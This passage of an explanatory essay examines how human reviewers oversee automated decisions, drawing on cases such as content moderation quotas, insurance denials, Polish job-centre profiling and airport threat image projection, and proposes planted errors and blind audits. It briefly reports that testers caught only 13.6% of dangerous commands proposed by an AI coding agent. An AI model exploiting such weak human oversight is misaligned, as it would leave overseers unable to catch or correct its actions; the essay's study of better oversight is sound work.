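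The evidence can go out of date. A reviewer who improves the results of today's software may worsen those of a better version, so an agency would have to repeat the test after each major update or quota increase. Small agencies might not be able to afford this, though they could share results if they used the same system for the same work.

Green's conclusion that people mostly can't oversee algorithms may also be too broad. Much of the evidence comes from short experiments, and the results differ between tasks. But the proposal doesn't depend on that conclusion, because an agency whose reviewers do well at a particular job should be able to demonstrate it.

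### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't prevent an error may still take the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, called this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

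One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish pointed out that automation had left pilots with less practice flying by hand, then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

The law can divide the blame, as it did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, and the operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention and also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator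 later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The operator had agreed to watch the road and was partly to blame for not doing so. But Uber had designed a job that required someone to stay alert for hours while almost nothing went wrong. People are bad at that, and punishing the operator did not change the job.

SmarterArticles argues that SB 947 carries the same risk, because a reviewer signs a decision that depends heavily on a vendor's model and a threshold someone else chose. The reviewer's legal risk may be smaller than this suggests, because these laws put their main duties on organisations, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber, not its staff. But a manager can still blame a reviewer for missing an error in the 30 seconds they had. The platform directive bans punishing overseers for doing their job, but it may not protect an overseer if the platform accuses them of doing it badly.

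### What a required reviewer makes possible

The best argument for these mandates is that a person who has to make or review a decision can explain it, hear objections and correct it, as well as try to catch errors. A driver who lost an account because passengers gave false bad ratings needs to tell somebody with the power to restore it. Even a system with a very low error rate will make some mistakes, and the people affected need a way to challenge them.

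A mandate also lets courts examine the human review itself. The Amsterdam judges could ask who Uber's reviewers were and what they knew because human involvement mattered under the law. The insurance lawsuits have continued partly because state law or the insurers' own documents promised decisions by medical staff. Without such a promise, a company could reply that its software had made the decision as intended, and the patient would have to show that the result was wrong.

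These benefits usually come after the harm, and only if someone complains. A driver may have lost months of income by the time a court rules, and most people with a wrongly denied $350 claim will never go to court. The risk of a lawsuit might still make a company more careful with everyone's cases, but less so if penalties are low or violations are unlikely to be detected.

Green's proposal and a legal right to a reviewer can work together. A law could require an agency to prove, before it adopts a system, that reviewers catch enough errors at the planned pace, and also to name a person who will hear each complaint. The first rule would help people who never complain, and the second would help those whose cases the tests did not anticipate.

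Both need good records. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules, calls for records of what reviewers considered. For a reviewer with a quota, useful records would also include the time spent on each case, that day's targets and the consequences of missing them. If the person challenging a decision has to prove that the review was a formality, a company gains by not keeping these records. The Amsterdam court and Colorado's rules reverse that incentive by making the company prove that the review was real.

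## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main groups of reviewers, all of whom check something that a machine has produced, sorted or flagged.

| Reviewers | What sets the pace | Time per item | What they are scored on | What disagreeing costs them | Does anyone measure missed errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderators in India | Quota from an employer or client | 19 seconds | Speed and accuracy | Extra steps for some actions, and possibly a lost mark | Auditors check samples, but there are no public results |
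| Amazon's video reviewers | Timer and ranking against colleagues | 5.7 to 13 seconds on one list | Speed and accuracy | Little, since the software has usually failed to give an answer | Amazon scores accuracy but has not published results |
| German breast-screening radiologists | Their own judgement and the queue | Median of 16 seconds for exams tagged normal | No known agreement target | A discussion with colleagues | Follow-up will reveal some missed cancers |
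| Cytotechnologists in Indianapolis | Laboratory's goals, under a legal cap | 3.7 to 5 minutes | Speed and rechecked slides | A full examination of the slide | Yes, through rechecks |
| Cigna's doctors | A tool that submits denials in batches | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Cases handled, on a monthly scorecard | Time to find the patient's records | Only when patients appeal |
| naviHealth's care coordinators | Not public | Not public | Keeping stays within 1% of the forecast | Discipline or dismissal, according to a lawsuit | Only when patients appeal |
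| Chatbot raters | Contractor's time limit | Often a few minutes | Speed, and standards that many find unclear | Unpaid time | No public results |
| Claude Code users | The agent | Not published | Nothing | An interruption to their work | In one experiment, where testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |

Organisations know much more about how fast reviewers work than about what they miss. Laboratories that screen cervical smears do routinely look for missed errors, but they recheck too few slides to tell a careful reviewer from a hasty one.

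### Why a reviewer lets an error through

More time per decision would help the Indian moderator, but probably not the reviewers in the other cases. A moderator who misjudges a post in 19 seconds might get it right in a minute. A naviHealth coordinator may know that a patient needs another week and still have a reason to keep to the forecast. Cigna's doctors, according to former employees, did not see the records that could have shown a denial was wrong. A German radiologist may spend 16 seconds on a mammogram because there is nothing to find.

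Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues cite in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which they may lose when exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. By this standard, Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked the knowledge, and naviHealth's coordinators had a reason not to use their power.

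An organisation can find out what is holding its reviewers back by changing one condition at a time and measuring how many known errors they catch. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| What limits the reviewers | Catch rate now | With five times as long | With no agreement target | With the full case file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 15% | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Penalties for disagreeing | 15% | 15% | 70% | 15% |
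| Missing information | 15% | 15% | 15% | 65% |
| Nothing, because errors are easy to see | 95% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Real results would be less clear, because the causes combine. A doctor who gets the full record but has only a second to read it won't catch any more errors, so some changes are worth testing together. Reviewers also have to believe that nobody is secretly scoring how often they agree with the AI. If no change raises a low catch rate, the reviewers may lack the skill for the job, or the errors may be too hard for anyone to spot.

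### What a low override rate means

From 2014 to 2019, software advised staff at Poland's job centres on how to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with different access to training and other help. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, the software put 2% of people in the first group, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third group, rated hardest to employ, could not use most of the programmes. A later government withdrew the software after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it violated data protection standards (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

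The software calculated each person's group from the answers to 24 questions. It answered eight from existing records, and a clerk filled in the other 16 after an interview. The clerk could then change the result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports a ministry figure that clerks did this in 0.58% of cases.

Although this looks like rubber-stamping, 49.3% of clerks had changed a result at least once, so many were willing to disagree occasionally. But they had reasons to leave the result alone. Anyone who changed it had to type a justification, and a message highlighted in green warned that the system recorded every change. Clerks also had little time to think. In 2014 each was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the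 clerk's questions.

Clerks could also influence the result less visibly by choosing which answers to enter. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one clerk entered "too much competition" if she thought the person's only problem was the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation if she thought it was hygiene. Clerks who steered the answers could get the result they wanted without an override, so the 0.58% understates their influence, though not all of that influence helped the unemployed person.

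The low figure doesn't show that the software was good either. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?", 2021), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska showed that the software's data and statistical model fell short of basic methodological standards. Their finding doesn't depend on an error rate, but without one nobody can say how many results the clerks should have changed.

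Clerks may also have seen little point in changing a result. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any of these programmes, so moving someone to a better group might not have helped them. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on machines, and finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped how the Polish clerks oversaw the software.

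Even a complete record of overrides could not separate good review from bad. With e, c and f defined as before:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Two very different systems can produce the Polish figure, as these invented cases show:

| System | Machine's error rate | Catch rate | False overrides, share of correct outputs | Override rate | Errors left in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
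| Good machine, attentive reviewer | 0.5% | 96% | 0.1% | 0.58% | 12 |
| Poor machine, idle reviewer | 20% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.58% | 1,958 |

Green notes that some European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. Such agreement is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but frequent disagreement doesn't show that the review is good. Green cites research showing that American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London agreed with the software too often, judging a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

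Time per item is also an ambiguous measure of review quality. An Amazon reviewer could judge a two-second clip properly in a few seconds, while a Polish clerk could interview someone for an hour and still have no box to tick for homelessness. A long time may mean that the case was hard, the computer was slow or the reviewer took a break. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read a medical record in one second. When times are longer, an organisation has to measure which errors its reviewers catch.

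### Planted threats at airports

Airport security screeners search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear, so many airports use a system called threat image projection to add fake ones. It inserts a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, they check the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further.

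These seeded test items measure what screeners miss and also make threats less rare, which should counter the tendency to overlook rare things. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests of 474 screeners. Scores on the fake threats predicted how well screeners did in the covert tests. Earlier evidence was mixed, since Mitroff and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

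It takes a lot of planted items to score one person fairly. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners missed more than 10% of them on average. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. They cite advice that a score should reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before it has consequences for an individual. A standard formula, which fitted their data, predicts how reliability rises with the number of items:

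new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and k is the new test's length divided by the current test's length. If a 100-item test has a reliability of 0.7, it would need about 171 items to reach 0.8 and 386 to reach 0.9. If planted test items made up 1% of the 1,500 posts an Indian moderator reviews each day, the employer would have 386 results after 26 working days. At the same rate, a radiologist who read 50 scans a day would need about three years. Planted items are therefore most practical in the high-volume jobs where quotas are tightest.

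The planted items also have to be hard enough that reviewers' scores differ. In an earlier study of cabin baggage, reliability was no higher than 0.58, possibly because screeners found nearly all the fake threats and so had very similar scores.

Test images also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from a large airport's system. About one image in six looked artificial. In one, a laptop, a watch and a belt lay in line with the tray, but the bomb was at an odd angle. Screeners found badly aligned threats more easily, though this barely changed their overall scores. Without such flaws, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

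A system that adds threats to real bags doesn't measure false alarms, so screeners could raise their scores by flagging more bags. An employer can prevent this by also planting cases where the right decision is to do nothing. For people who review AI, a planted error has to include a wrong answer from the machine, as Anthropic's dangerous commands did. The machine's own past mistakes are probably the best source of planted errors, because reviewers may easily spot an invented one that no real system would make.

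Employers can also use planted items to decide how long people should work without a break. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' performance on planted threats fell after only ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed positions about every 20 minutes.

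### Checking a sample blind

Planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, an organisation can have a second person decide a random sample of finished cases without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's decision.

The sample has to be large if errors are rare. When a machine is wrong 5% of the time, a sample of 1,000 cases contains about 50 errors. If the first reviewer corrected 20 of them, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, the same precision requires 5,000 cases, which would take about 417 hours to check at five minutes each. Planting errors is therefore a much quicker way to test reviewers when the machine is rarely wrong.

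A blind review can still miss errors that the auditors share with the machine. Agarwal and colleagues say that a more varied group of auditors and regular replacement of the test cases can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. They also want someone outside the organisation to fix the sample size in advance, because an organisation that audits fewer cases is less likely to find convincing evidence that it missed its target.

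### Changing the reviewer's job

Once an organisation knows why its reviewers miss errors, it can choose a suitable remedy. A volume cap helps reviewers who lack time, though the evidence for caps is suggestive, not conclusive. Cytotechnologists reported fewer abnormal slides when they sped up, and radiologists made more known errors on busy shifts, but neither study randomly assigned people to different workloads. A cap doesn't help reviewers who can't see the relevant file or who lose marks for disagreeing.

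It may cost employers less to make approving and rejecting take equal effort. Polish clerks had to justify a change but not an approval. If typing a justification took two minutes (an invented figure), a clerk whose interview was of average length would spend 38% longer on a case if they changed the decision. An employer could ask for a one-sentence reason whichever way the reviewer decides. This would slow down every approval but give people a stated reason to challenge if the decision was wrong.

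The evidence for making reviewers' options take equal effort comes from cases where one option took more work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska name the need to justify changes as one reason clerks rarely changed results, and some Indian moderators avoided a menu that took extra steps. Neither study tested a system in which the options took equal effort. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer also keeps them from simply approving it, though experiments with this approach have had mixed results.

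Scoring reviewers on the errors they catch would reward them for finding mistakes, which an agreement target discourages. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who find too few planted threats, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their detection scores. The evidence from Buser and colleagues shows that these scores measure something real, but it doesn't show that tying rewards to them makes screeners better at finding threats.

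Such a score should also count false overrides. Suppose an employer plants 50 wrong machine outputs and 50 correct ones. A reviewer gains a point for fixing a wrong output and loses a point for changing a correct one. Someone who approves everything or rejects everything scores zero. A reviewer who fixes 35 of the wrong outputs and changes 5 of the correct ones scores 30. The employer can increase the reward or the penalty if one kind of mistake does more harm.

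### Fewer items, longer checks

Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops explored how people experienced the task, not whether checking selectively catches more errors, but an invented example shows how it could.

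Suppose a moderator has eight hours to review 1,500 items, which include 75 errors. At 19 seconds per item, with a catch rate of 15%, the moderator finds about 11 errors. Now suppose the machine selects the 300 items it scores as riskiest, and these contain 45 of the errors. In the same eight hours, the moderator can spend 96 seconds on each. If the catch rate rises to 70%, the moderator finds about 31 errors, nearly three times as many. The other 1,200 items, which contain 30 errors, go through unread.

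This result assumes the machine can place 60% of its errors in the riskiest 20% of items. It also assumes a generous improvement in the catch rate. Under the earlier search formula, a reviewer who catches 15% of errors in 19 seconds would catch about 56% in 96 seconds. The next table shows how much the result depends on both assumptions.

| Errors among the 300 selected items | Found at a 70% catch rate | Found at a 56% catch rate |
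|---|---|---|
| 15 (no better than a random selection) | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 21.0 | 16.7 |
| 45 | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| 60 | 42.0 | 33.4 |

If the machine's ranking is no better than chance, the moderator would find slightly more errors by skimming all 1,500 items. But if the ranking is even moderately good, selective review finds more errors at either catch rate.

The German mammography study suggests that some software can sort cases very well. In the control group, the exams that the software classified as normal made up 53% of the total but contained only about 2% of the cancers that radiologists found, according to figures from Eisemann and colleagues. But the software had rated all of these cancers as highly unsuspicious. Software that sorts cases very well can therefore still fail to flag its most confident errors.

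A small random sample can reveal some of these confident errors. Suppose the moderator uses 30 of the 300 longer checks on random items from the 1,200 that would otherwise go unread. The sample would include less than one error per shift on average, but about 15 over 20 shifts. At a 70% catch rate, the moderator would find about ten of them. If that number suddenly doubled, the organisation would have a reason to investigate the machine.

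Selective review also raises the share of wrong items the reviewer sees. In the example, 15% of the selected items are wrong, compared with 5% of the full queue, so the reviewer is less likely to grow used to approving everything. But they may become too suspicious, as the Swedish radiologists did when cancers were unusually common.

### The case for dropping routine review

If hurried reviewers make the results worse, the organisation has a good reason to stop using them. The moderator who skims all 1,500 items fixes about 11 errors. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 1,425 correct outputs, they add about 14. That leaves about 78 errors, compared with 75 from the machine alone. Without the review, the moderator would also have eight hours for other work.

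They could spend that time on audits, appeals or improving the system. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that automated systems already decide essentially every item within their scope unless the law requires human review, and that people now measure the quality of those decisions. Improving the system's design can help many more people than working on individual cases. For example, an official who added the missing answer for homelessness to the Polish list could have improved the form for everyone, whereas a clerk who found a way around the omission affected one person's result.

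Green makes a similar argument about governments. If officials don't trust an algorithm to run without frequent overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it. But Green doesn't want governments to leave decisions to machines alone.

The case for dropping routine review is strongest when the machine has done better in a fair test, its mistakes are easy to reverse and the people affected will notice them. Someone whose holiday photo disappears can notice and appeal, but a patient who loses nursing care may come to harm before an appeal succeeds. Unemployed people in Poland had no way to appeal against their classification, and some didn't know they had been classified.

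The company that saves money by cutting reviewers usually also decides how much money and staff audits and appeals get. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the company can make its record look better by granting fewer appeals. It may also struggle to find good auditors in the long run, since people learn to judge difficult cases partly by deciding ordinary ones.

A company that compares the machine only with its existing reviewers may also miss a better option. In the invented example, the machine alone leaves 75 errors and the machine with a hurried moderator leaves 78, which favors dropping review over keeping it as it is. A moderator who checked only the 300 riskiest items, with the same 1% rate of false overrides, would leave about 46.
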